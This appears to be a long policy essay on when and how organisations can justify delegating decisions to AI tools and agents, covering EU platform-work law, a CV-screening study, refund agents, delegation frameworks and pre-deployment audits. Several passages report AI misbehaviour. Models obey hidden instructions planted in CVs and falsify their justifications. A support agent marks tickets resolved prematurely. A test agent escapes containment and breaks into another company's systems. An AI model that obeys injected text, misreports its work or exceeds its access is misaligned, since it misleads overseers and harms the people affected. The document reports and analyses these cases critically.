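In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to settle whether negotiating with workers slows down useful technology, as employers sometimes say, but the result is evidence against assuming that consultation must reduce productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano also warn that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, because by then the employer has signed the contract.

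### Decisions that only a person may make

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. A company may not automate that decision, however good its reasons. It may still let software assign work and influence pay, but it must tell workers how the system judges them and consult their representatives before changing it. Workers can also obtain human review of significant decisions and contest them (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)).

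A Human Rights Watch survey described by Simet and Bacciarelli suggests why dismissal gets special treatment. Nearly a third of the platform workers surveyed in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Roughly one worker in seven therefore lost access to paid work despite doing nothing wrong. These are workers' own reports from one American state, so the European rate may differ.

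The directive requires the people who oversee these systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them. A court could enforce that requirement against a platform that tried to satisfy this rule with token approvals.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and, it appears, Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so a courier in Berlin whose account is closed by an app must rely on older law for now.

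Older law can still be effective against a decision to delegate. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although the fine came after the drivers had lost their work.

None of this protects a warehouse worker with an ordinary contract, so the European Commission is planning a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and assess work. As of 7 December 2026, the Commission was due to publish the proposal on 15 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to make employers assess the risks before introducing a system, suspend harmful systems, and remain responsible for software they buy from vendors. They also want collective bargaining to cover whether and how a firm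 introduces a system. Such bargaining would cover the decision to delegate, which a risk assessment alone might not, as Article 27 of the AI Act shows.

### Are language models ready to screen CVs?

An employer that owes nobody a justification might still want to know whether its tool works. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on a task that many employers now give such models.

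The researchers started with job descriptions for 14 roles in India, from software engineering to surgery. For each role they generated a baseline CV with exactly the required qualifications, then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. This gave them 210 CVs, and they knew which versions should do better for each role. Fifteen experts in these fields agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average. The researchers then asked the models to judge the CVs in six ways: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four.

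The models responded best to changes in qualifications when asked for a score out of 100, and worst when asked for a yes or no. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from the software engineer's CV, one model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still answered "shortlist" every time. An employer that asked this model only for a yes or no would not have learned from its answers that any qualifications were missing.

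When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first, so a candidate's chances could depend on the order in which the software loaded the files.

The models showed no statistically significant bias for or against surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes. But scores for individual names could differ sharply. For one weakened software CV, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both names had scored 85 on the full CV. The researchers searched the results for such cases afterwards and found differences in both directions, so the cases aren't evidence of caste bias. But they show that an audit of group averages, like New York's, can miss large differences between two people with the same qualifications.

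The second half of the study tested whether users and candidates could interfere with shortlisting. Without permission rules, the models obeyed 65% of requests from an unauthorised user to drop a requirement and shortlist someone. Clear permission rules cut this to about 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the system's instructions reduced it further. Three of the four models also often followed instructions that a candidate had hidden in a CV. The same kind of marking greatly reduced this for two of them, but Nemotron kept following the hidden instructions.

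In all 93 cases where such interference reversed a decision, it also introduced a fault in the stated justification. In one example, the model changed its record of a missing qualification from "not met" to "met". A manager who checked only the written reasons would have seen no problem with the candidate.

Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole configuration, including the model, the question, the cutoff and the permissions. That seems right, so an employer can't rely on a vendor's general claim that its model is good at reading CVs. If the employer changes the model or the cutoff, it needs to test again. The study gives employers a practical way to find configurations that aren't ready.

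The experiments can't show that using a particular configuration is justified. The CVs were synthetic, and the researchers say their experiments don't establish whether the scores predict success at work or how recruiters would use them. A model could detect every missing qualification even if the required qualifications have little to do with the job. All four models were also open-weight, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

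### The employer's case

Employers have good reasons to want help from AI, most obviously the volume of applications. If a company received around 10,000 applications for 100 places and a recruiter spent four minutes on each, reading them all would take about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work. Candidates would wait longer, and the recruiter would read the 9,000th application less carefully than those she read on the first morning.

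Yet at £25 an hour, those 667 hours would cost about £17,000, or £170 for each person hired, which is modest for a job that pays £25,000 a year. The company might still prefer software, but it would have to justify that choice by speed or quality, because a claim that it couldn't afford to read the applications would be hard to believe. A company with 500,000 applications could make that claim more convincingly. Either company could also set a clear minimum requirement and choose whom to interview by lottery among those who meet it. This would be cheap and wouldn't imply that the applicants chosen were better than the others who qualified.

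The next argument is consistency. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, whom Roy and colleagues cite, found that when managers made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations, the people they hired tended to leave sooner. This is evidence that discretion can make hiring worse, but it supports the use of validated tests, and a language model whose choice depends on which CV came first doesn't judge applicants consistently. Consistency can also do harm when many employers buy the same product. An applicant whom one prejudiced recruiter rejects can try elsewhere, but a flaw in widely used software may count against her at many firms.

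The employer's strongest argument for using AI is that human recruiters are biased. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with typically white names got about 50% more calls than the same CVs with typically Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent around 83,000 applications to large American companies. Typically Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points on average, but roughly a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. An employer therefore can't rely on general evidence of human bias to justify using AI. If its own recruiters are among the most biased, even a mediocre tool could make its hiring fairer, but if they are careful, the tool might be worse. The employer can find out at little expense by sending its recruiters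 matched CVs under different names.

Some employers could justify delegating part of the process. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a person or an AI voice system. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. One month is a short time, and customer service is an unusually standardised job. But the firm compared the system with its own interviewers and looked at what happened after hiring, which neither a New York bias audit nor a CV test would have required.

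## What changes when the delegate is an AI agent?

The AI interviewer in the Philippines asked applicants questions, but recruiters still decided whom to hire. An AI agent can also carry out the decision. It pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as an email account or a payment system, with little supervision of each step.

Suppose an online shop wants help with refunds. It could buy a tool that scores each request, which staff then approve or reject. Or it could use an agent that reads the customer's email, looks up the order, asks the courier whether the parcel arrived, and sends the money. The shop has to justify either choice, but the agent is harder to justify because its task is open-ended, its authority comes from access to accounts, staff may give it new tasks all day, and it can pass work to other agents.

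### From scoring refunds to paying them

A scoring tool only returns a score, so the shop can run it on 1,000 old requests and count the mistakes. An agent told to "clear the refund queue and keep customers happy" has to work out what that involves. It might offer vouchers, close complaints or argue with the courier, and nobody can list every sequence of steps in advance. A vague goal can also hide what the delegator was prepared to accept, as in the die-roll experiments, where people who set a goal cheated more than people who wrote rules.

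People who give an agent a task also give it discretion over how to do it, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. One company measured its agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix. The posts can't show how common such failures are, because people mostly write about experiences that annoyed them. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures participants rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

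The shop also has to think differently about authority, because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can do whatever its passwords and tools allow. If the shop connects the agent to an account that can send £5,000, it has delegated authority over £5,000, even if it tells the agent never to refund more than £50. Zhu and Cai (2026) stress in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that this authority is separate from ability, since a company can give a weak model broad access and a strong one none. They reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found that agents' new ways of acting were better documented than ways to verify and undo what agents do.

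*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a case that shows how far an agent's access can extend. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben rejects the claim that the model "went rogue", because the agent was still pursuing the task it had been given, and he argues that it is OpenAI's choices that need explaining.

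Buying a scoring tool usually involves a contract and a manager's signature, but an employee can delegate to an agent by typing "sort out yesterday's complaints". If 20 people each give the agent 15 tasks a day, they make 300 small decisions to delegate. If each decision took ten minutes to justify in writing, they would spend 50 hours a day in total on justifications.

Finally, the shop's agent may hand part of the task to another agent. It might ask the courier's agent whether a parcel arrived, and that agent might ask one run by a local delivery firm. The shop chose neither agent and may not know that the delivery firm's agent exists.

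### Who is liable when agents delegate to each other?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, offers the most detailed proposal for such chains. It defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that assign a task and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. Splitting a job into pieces therefore also requires somebody to settle what each agent may do and who answers for the result.

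Each agent in the chain should pass on less authority than it has. The refund agent can let the courier's agent read one delivery record, but it shouldn't pass on access to the shop's payment account or customer list. Then a fault at the far end of the chain can't spread to everything the shop owns. Tomašev and colleagues would also cut off access along the whole chain if an agent started behaving suspiciously.

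Liability moves in the opposite direction. Suppose the delivery firm's agent wrongly reports that a £180 coat never arrived, and the refund agent pays the customer. Under the proposal, the shop can hold the supplier of its refund agent liable. The supplier can then claim from the courier, and the courier from the delivery firm. Nobody can escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. Each agent must also check the work of the one below it and pass up a signed record of that check. The record shows who vouched for the delivery report, but the report may still be false.

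The longer the chain, the less reasonable it is to expect the shop to audit the far end. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the person who started it, or stop and ask that person for fresh authority. The refund agent might reach a firebreak whenever its answer depends on an agent the shop has never approved.

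It is hard to say what it means for an agent to accept liability. Knowing she could lose her job may stop a clerk from paying refunds to her friends, but an agent has no job, money or reputation of its own to lose. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" and concludes that the people and institutions around an agent must build in controls before it acts. He doubts that giving agents a stake in their own survival would help, since they might resist shutdown or hide their defects.

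A firebreak therefore works only if a company with enough money to cover the liability backs the agent. If the shop runs the refund agent itself, accepting liability achieves nothing because the shop would be insuring itself. It would have to use the other option and ask a person. Tomašev and colleagues mention deposits and insurance, but their paper proposes a design and reports no trial of these arrangements. To limit approval fatigue, they would let low-risk work proceed and demand more attention from people when the stakes or the uncertainty rise.

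### The delegation envelope

Asking for approval less often means deciding in advance what the agent may do alone. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of permitted actions a "delegation envelope". An action falls inside it only if four conditions hold together:

| Condition | Their example: rebooking a work trip | The refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is the task someone asked for | The traveller arrives before the rescheduled meeting | The customer wants a refund, not a replacement |
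| It rests on permitted evidence | The current travel policy, and fares less than 15 minutes old | The order and delivery records, not only the customer's email |
| It uses a permitted method | The agent holds a fare and releases it if approval fails | The money goes back to the card that paid |
| The agent has the authority | A domestic trip in the same cabin, for at most 200 more | The amount is within the shop's limit |

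The agent acts on its own inside the envelope of its authority, asks before acting at the boundary, and must refer the case to someone or do nothing outside it. An answer can therefore be correct without being authorised. For example, an agent could find a perfect flight and still have no right to buy it.

An agent has to interpret emails and records, so it can't be certain that all four conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore also give a version with probabilities. The agent may act if the probability that all four conditions hold meets a threshold, which never falls as the action becomes more serious.

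They don't say how to set the threshold, but the shop could work it out from its costs. Suppose it costs £2 for a person to check a refund, the check catches every mistake, and a mistaken refund loses the full amount. The agent should then pay without a check only if the expected loss is no more than £2:

(1 − probability that all four conditions hold) × amount ≤ £2

For a £20 refund, the agent needs to be at least 90% sure, and for a £200 refund at least 99%. If it is 98% sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, it is about 92% sure that all of them hold (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). It may pay the £20 refund but must ask about the £200 one.

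This calculation works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If the agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, each £200 refund loses the shop £20 on average, ten times the cost of a check. The calculation also leaves out the customer's losses. A wrong refusal costs her the money and may cost the shop nothing, so a threshold based only on the shop's losses would let the agent refuse people far too easily.

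Actions that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a person who may draft payments and approve them, but may not do both for the same payment. An agent with a limit of £50 per refund could pay a £180 claim in four refunds of £45. The shop needs to limit the total refunded for each order as well as the size of each refund.

Armesto and Kolb present a framework but report no test of it. They also note that "authorised" means only that an action follows the organisation's policy, which may be a bad one. If the shop's policy is to refuse every customer who has lost her receipt, an agent's refusal is authorised.

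### Does the agent need to share the shop's priorities?

An envelope limits an agent, but the shop still has to decide whether to use an agent whose priorities differ from its own. People often delegate to others with different priorities, such as a financial adviser who charges more than they would like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when such delegation is rational.

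In their model, the delegator compares the results she expects from deciding herself and from letting the agent decide. She considers the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its preferences match hers) and its reach (which decisions and options it has access to). She may be uncertain about all three.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8, each equally likely. Always opening it earns her $2.00 on average. Bob sees one of the two amounts that aren't in the box, so he knows more than she does. If he shared her preferences, letting him decide would earn her about $2.33. But half the time he values opening the box at $4 more than she does, and half the time at $3 less. He therefore sometimes opens the box when she would want it left shut, and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. Her average falls to about $1.92,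 slightly below the $2.00 she could earn without him, because his better information doesn't quite make up for his different preferences.

A delegate's greater reach can reverse that result. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two that always pay. They have the same beliefs and preferences, and each is equally likely to face any of the boxes available to them. Alice would earn about $0.67 per box and Bob $1.90, so she would do better by delegating even if Bob kept $1.00 per box. An agent with greater reach can also get into worse situations than a person could, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

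The main finding is that Alice should delegate all possible decisions to Bob only if, once she knew what he believed and preferred, she would agree with how he ranks the options. Otherwise, they would still disagree about some pair of options, and a decision between just those two could come up. Delegating everything therefore requires near-perfect alignment. If Alice delegates only a limited set of decisions, she can accept disagreements that are unlikely to matter, as long as she expects to gain overall.

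For example, an agent that is slightly too generous may overpay small refunds by £1 on average while saving £3 of staff time on each, so the shop gains £2 a refund. That gain doesn't justify letting the same agent rewrite the returns policy, where the same generosity could cost far more.

The model assumes that both sides have consistent preferences and choose whatever they expect to be best, which is not true of most people or AI systems. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if universal delegation is this demanding with idealized agents, it will be harder with real ones. The model also counts only what the delegator values, so a shop that doesn't care about wrongly refused customers could rationally use an agent that refuses too many people.

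### What goes into a delegation register?

Someone also has to keep track of what the shop has delegated. *HAIF*, the framework that forbids implicit delegation, relies on a register that staff update as they work. An entry for small refunds might look like this:

| Entry | What the shop writes |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Refunds of up to £20 for parcels that didn't arrive |
| Owner | A named customer service supervisor |
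| Level of autonomy | The agent pays, and staff check 20% of refunds afterwards |
| Reasons | The rules are clear, results are easy to check, mistakes are cheap, and the agent has done this task well |
| Record so far | Errors found and time spent on checks in each two-week period |

The reasons correspond to HAIF's four questions about any task: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad a mistake would be, and how well the system has done on that task, regardless of its record on others. The answers determine whether AI can be used at all and, if so, at which of four levels, from helping a person to working independently within set limits.

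HAIF recommends that an agent spend at least three work cycles at the lowest level, five at the next and eight at the third before moving up. With two-week cycles, it would take at least 32 weeks to reach the top. Any team member can move it down at once, without formal approval. That asymmetry is sensible, because the person who first notices a problem may be too junior to win an argument about it.

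The owner doesn't have to read every result. At the higher levels, she may only check that the monitoring worked. HAIF requires a named person on the grounds that nobody has enough reason to maintain standards if a "process" is responsible. But if the supervisor can't reduce the workload or switch off the agent, naming her in the register does little more than give others someone to blame.

HAIF has two gaps that matter for agents. It deliberately leaves out chains of agents, so the register wouldn't show that the refund agent relies on the courier's agent. It also assumes that people hand over separate tasks, although many now work with AI in long conversations where neither side clearly produces the result. HAIF suggests that they stop every 25 to 30 minutes and state, without AI help, what they have decided and why. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a workplace, and its recommended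 numbers are estimates.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched official guidance on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. For the shop, the first part comes closest to a justification for delegating, because it applies before the agent has paid anyone.

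The framework covers organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The shop therefore couldn't excuse a wrongful refusal by saying the agent came from a vendor.

Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that users should at least know what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. This matters when individual staff delegate tasks. For example, an employee who asks an agent to "sort out" a complaint should know whether it can send money.

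Singapore updated the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding case studies from firms such as Google and Workday and guidance on the risks of several agents working together (MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026)). Companies' experience should make the guidance more practical, but voluntary guidance doesn't by itself create a forum that can reject a company's reasons for using an agent.

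### The case against high autonomy

Registers and envelopes are based on the assumption that some agents should have considerable freedom. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people rise as users give up more control. They are most concerned about safety, because accidents can take lives and damage other things people value.

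Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the obvious compromise, keeping a person in charge of an agent that does most of the work, weakens the oversight it depends on. Since nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand, someone has to watch the agent as it works. That person must pursue her own goal while also granting permissions, checking facts and anticipating harm, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it.

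She also gets worse at the job through lack of practice, as caseworkers do when they follow a ranking of households for years. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less able to step in as machines do more. Mitchell and colleagues add that the supervisor's decline could also make the agents worse, because developers commonly use human feedback to train models. If a tired supervisor approves bad refunds, a later model could learn from her approvals.

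The 2026 paper recommends that developers slow people down at important moments and help them regain an overview, but it doesn't call for a ban. It also recommends that employers rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. HAIF and Tomašev et al. similarly suggest giving people some work that an agent could have done. Handling 50 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests herself, at four minutes each, would take the supervisor a little over three hours a week.

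Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from users' own accounts, so it is uncertain how quickly a supervisor of agents would lose her skills. The argument is also weaker for small refunds than for medical treatment, because the shop can recover from a wrong £20 payment even if nobody notices it for a month. And if staff take ten days to pay a refund that an agent could pay in a minute, not using the agent also harms customers. The argument still rules out giving an agent access to the whole payment account on the ground that a supervisor will be watching.

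### Can one justification cover thousands of refunds?

The shop can't write 300 justifications a day and doesn't need to. Organisations already approve rules instead of individual acts. For instance, a manager may be allowed to spend up to £1,000 without asking. Finnish authorities likewise issue one deployment decision for each type of matter they automate.

This works when the reasons for delegating the class apply equally to each act in it. Small refunds for missing parcels are similar, the shop can check them later, and it can afford the mistakes. "Customer complaints" is a poor class because it includes both a late T-shirt and a wheelchair part that someone needs to leave the house, and a justification based on the T-shirt doesn't apply to the wheelchair part.

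The shop must also be able to tell when an act falls outside the class, and it shouldn't rely entirely on the agent for this. The payment system can enforce the £20 limit and return money only to the original card, whatever the agent concludes. No such control can establish whether a customer's story is plausible, so the shop needs test results and regular checks for that judgement.

Even a good justification for delegating a class of decisions doesn't tell a customer why the agent refused her a refund. One solution is to let the agent approve refunds but not refuse them. If it approves 850 of 1,000 weekly requests, staff have 150 left to read, which takes ten hours at four minutes each. That would keep most of the savings, and every refusal would come from a person who can explain it.

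People seem to draw similar distinctions in their own lives. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life. In 16% of answers, people wanted the AI to do none of the task, and in 15% they wanted it to do all of it. For travel, the figures were 10% and 21%, and for mental health and emotional support they were 32% and 10%.

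People wanted to delegate less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling, and more when they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Many people wanted an agent to do most of a job but wanted to make the commitment themselves. One person would let the agent find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

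Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy". Their evidence that people generally want final approval is weaker than that phrase suggests, since only about 9% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. Far more, 66%, asked the AI to help or work alongside them, which could mean many things. The participants had all used AI before, and most thought they knew a lot about it, so other people may want to keep more control. The participants were also deciding about their own appointments and holidays, whereas the shop's customers have no say in whether an agent handles their refunds.

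## How could a justification be audited before deployment?

The shop's customers have no good way to check its reasons for using a refund agent, so somebody has to check on their behalf, preferably before the agent starts paying people. None of the laws described earlier requires a full audit of a delegator's reasons. But organisations have already tried most of the parts of one, and they could put them together in six steps:

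1. Write down the claims that the justification depends on.
2. For each claim, name the evidence it needs and the result that would count as failure.
3. Collect the evidence.
4. Have someone independent judge it.
5. Set the stop conditions that will apply after launch.
6. Publish the claims, the results and the judgement, including any claims that failed.

The delegator has to decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends this for software that routes tasks to AI agents, and its examples include a minimum success rate and a maximum cost per success. Otherwise, a city that learns its model found need on 22% of home visits can easily convince itself that its minimum was always 20%.

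### Talking before building

A project is easiest to drop while it is still an idea, because nobody has spent much money on it or promised it to anyone. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed a tool for this stage, *The Situate AI Guidebook*, with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. It has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the system.

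A facilitator picks the topics, invites the people they concern, and notes where those people disagree. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining work, and the main counter-arguments with the agency's answers to them. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. The people who helped design the guidebook thought it impractical to require everyone to agree, so a report may recommend a project that some staff oppose.

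One question to ask is what new problems a tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. A developer at one agency could have asked this when managers wanted a model to find fraud that nobody suspected, because the model would have produced more referrals than investigators could handle.

The guidebook is for people who work at the agency, so residents mostly have to wait for the published report. Some frontline workers also wanted to meet without their managers first, because they might not speak freely with them present. Kawakami and colleagues have not yet tested whether agencies that use the guidebook make better decisions. Even a good discussion can only show that the decision depends on the model finding need on 30% of visits, not that the model does so.

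### Claims that can fail

Part of the city's list might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | The claim fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law lets the city choose households from these records | A written legal opinion, with all earlier advice attached | The opinion identifies no legal power, or leaves a serious objection unanswered |
| The model finds need on 30% of visits | A pilot | The whole 95% confidence interval lies below 30% |
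| The model is the best use of the money | The pilot and a full costing | The simple rule would find more households on the same budget |
| Caseworkers notice bad suggestions | A normal week's list with 20 plainly unsuitable households added | They miss more than four |

A claim such as "the model supports better outcomes" doesn't belong here, because no result would count against it.

### Running the system silently

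In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the system makes predictions about real cases while staff work as usual, without acting on the predictions. The organisation later compares the predictions with what happened.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did this with a model much like the city's. The county gives rental assistance roughly in the order people ask for it. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) instead ranked tenants facing eviction by their risk of becoming homeless within a year. In past data, an average of 20% of the 100 highest-ranked tenants went on to use homelessness services. For the best simple rule, which picked the tenants who had been homeless most recently, the figure was 15%. In September 2022 the researchers drew up a new list of 100 tenants. Within a year, 22 of them had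 used homelessness services, including 17 who had neither asked the county for help nor received rental assistance.

This was a stronger test than the one on past data because the model couldn't use information from the future, which it had done early in the project. The county sometimes added a person's age to its records only when that person later contacted a service, so the way the age appeared in the data partly revealed what the model was supposed to predict.

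But with only 100 people, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 30%, so this one list can't establish that the model beats a rule that succeeds 15% of the time. It also can't show whether giving these tenants money would have kept them housed. Vajiac and colleagues therefore planned a randomised trial as well.

Silent runs also show how many alerts staff would have to deal with, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out, and they catch faults that appear only under live conditions. In an experiment with software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected, and the other 40% appeared only when the new version ran silently on live inputs. However, nobody acts on the system's output during a silent run, so it can't show whether staff would follow bad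 advice.

An auditor should ask what the organisation compared the AI system's predictions with. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most studies reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the system's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. There are still no clear guidelines for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

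### The city's pilot

The city runs a pilot of 400 visits to learn what happens when caseworkers act on the model's list. Caseworkers visit 200 households from that list and 200 from the simple rule's, in random order. They aren't told which list a household came from, and they follow a written definition of need, so their opinion of the model can't affect what they record.

Randomising help can be hard to defend. The trial planned in Allegheny County would have withheld money from some eligible people who would otherwise have received it, so the researchers considered comparing people who called when funds were available with people who called after the funds had run out. The city largely avoids this problem because it is comparing two ways of choosing households and makes the same number of visits whichever list is better.

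Caseworkers find need on 44 of the 200 visits from the model's list, or 22%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 28%. The interval excludes 30%, so the claim fails. If the true rate were 30%, a result this low would occur only about 1% of the time. Caseworkers find need on 40 of the 200 visits chosen by the simple rule, or 20%, as expected.

At 22%, the model would find 110 households in 500 visits, against 180 for the simple rule with the same money. The model was already a poor buy at the vendor's price, but the pilot also tells the city what a fair price would be. The two options break even when

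0.20 × (500 + *x*) = 0.22 × 500

so *x* is 50 extra visits, compared with 250 if the claim had been true. If the vendor cut its price from 400 visits to 100, the city should still say no, because 600 visits under the rule would find 120 households.

The pilot doesn't show which list is better at picking households. The difference between them is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −6 to 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 20% and 30%, the city would need about 290 visits from each list, which is more than it makes in a year. A small city may have to share a pilot with its neighbours or decide with less certainty.

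The average could also hide a large difference between districts. The model might succeed on 30% of visits in one district and 14% in another. *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends breaking results down for this reason. But the city should name the districts in advance, because if it looks at enough small groups, the model will do well in one of them by luck.

### A claim no pilot can settle

The city can't learn from the pilot whether it may use records of people's rent arrears and energy debts to choose whom to visit. It has to answer that question before the pilot starts, because the pilot uses the same records.

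The evidence is a legal opinion that identifies the city's power to delegate the decision to an AI system, reviewed by a lawyer who hasn't worked on the project. The auditor should ask for all the advice the city received, not only the final version, because Robodebt's officials left their lawyers' warning out of the Cabinet proposal. An audit can't resolve uncertainty in the law, and a court may later disagree with the opinion.

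Since the claims need such different evidence, it helps to arrange them as an assurance case, a structured argument that engineers use to show that a system such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe. The main claim goes at the top, and the claims that would together make it true go underneath. Each of those rests on evidence, with any known doubts written beside it. A reader can then see which failures would defeat the whole argument.

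*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a version of this in Britain's National Health Service. The team ran an AI system with its output hidden from radiologists and used the findings to help prepare a formal safety case. But a safety case is narrower than a justification for delegating, because a tool can be safe and still be a worse use of money than another radiologist.

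An assurance case can also persuade the people who write it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. An auditor should therefore look for evidence that would refute the argument, not just check that every claim has a document attached.

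### Keeping some cases for people

A successful pilot shows only how well a system worked during the pilot. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes "prospective benchmarking," in which an agency that adopts an AI tool has staff decide a random share of cases without it, then compares the results. For example, the US Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, its software for flagging possible problems in disability decisions, for a random set of cases.

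The comparison can reveal bias, errors that people wouldn't make, and reviewers who merely follow the tool. It also keeps staff in practice and gives the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, even if the contractor keeps its method secret. The results arrive after launch, but the agency has to plan the comparison beforehand, while it still has people who can do the work. An auditor can check that the plan says how many cases to keep, who will decide them, and who will act on the results.

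Engstrom and Ho do not say how many cases an agency should keep, and the answer depends on how many it handles. If the city kept 50 of its 500 visits for the simple rule, after a year it would know the rule's success rate only to within about 11 percentage points. An agency with a million claims could keep 1% of them and know a similar rate to within one percentage point.

Software companies face the same problem when they release updates based on offline tests alone, because they stop collecting the evidence needed to check whether those tests still predict real results. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends running real experiments on a random share of the approved updates. The city could do this when its vendor changes the model.

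People who have worked with a tool may overlook whatever it overlooks, even when it is switched off. Engstrom and Ho would include staff with long experience from before the tool arrived, but this only works until those people retire. Staff who fear for their jobs might also try unusually hard on the comparison cases, and supporters of the tool might imitate it. Working in teams makes such behavior harder, and some extra effort could be welcome if it reveals errors the tool should learn to catch.

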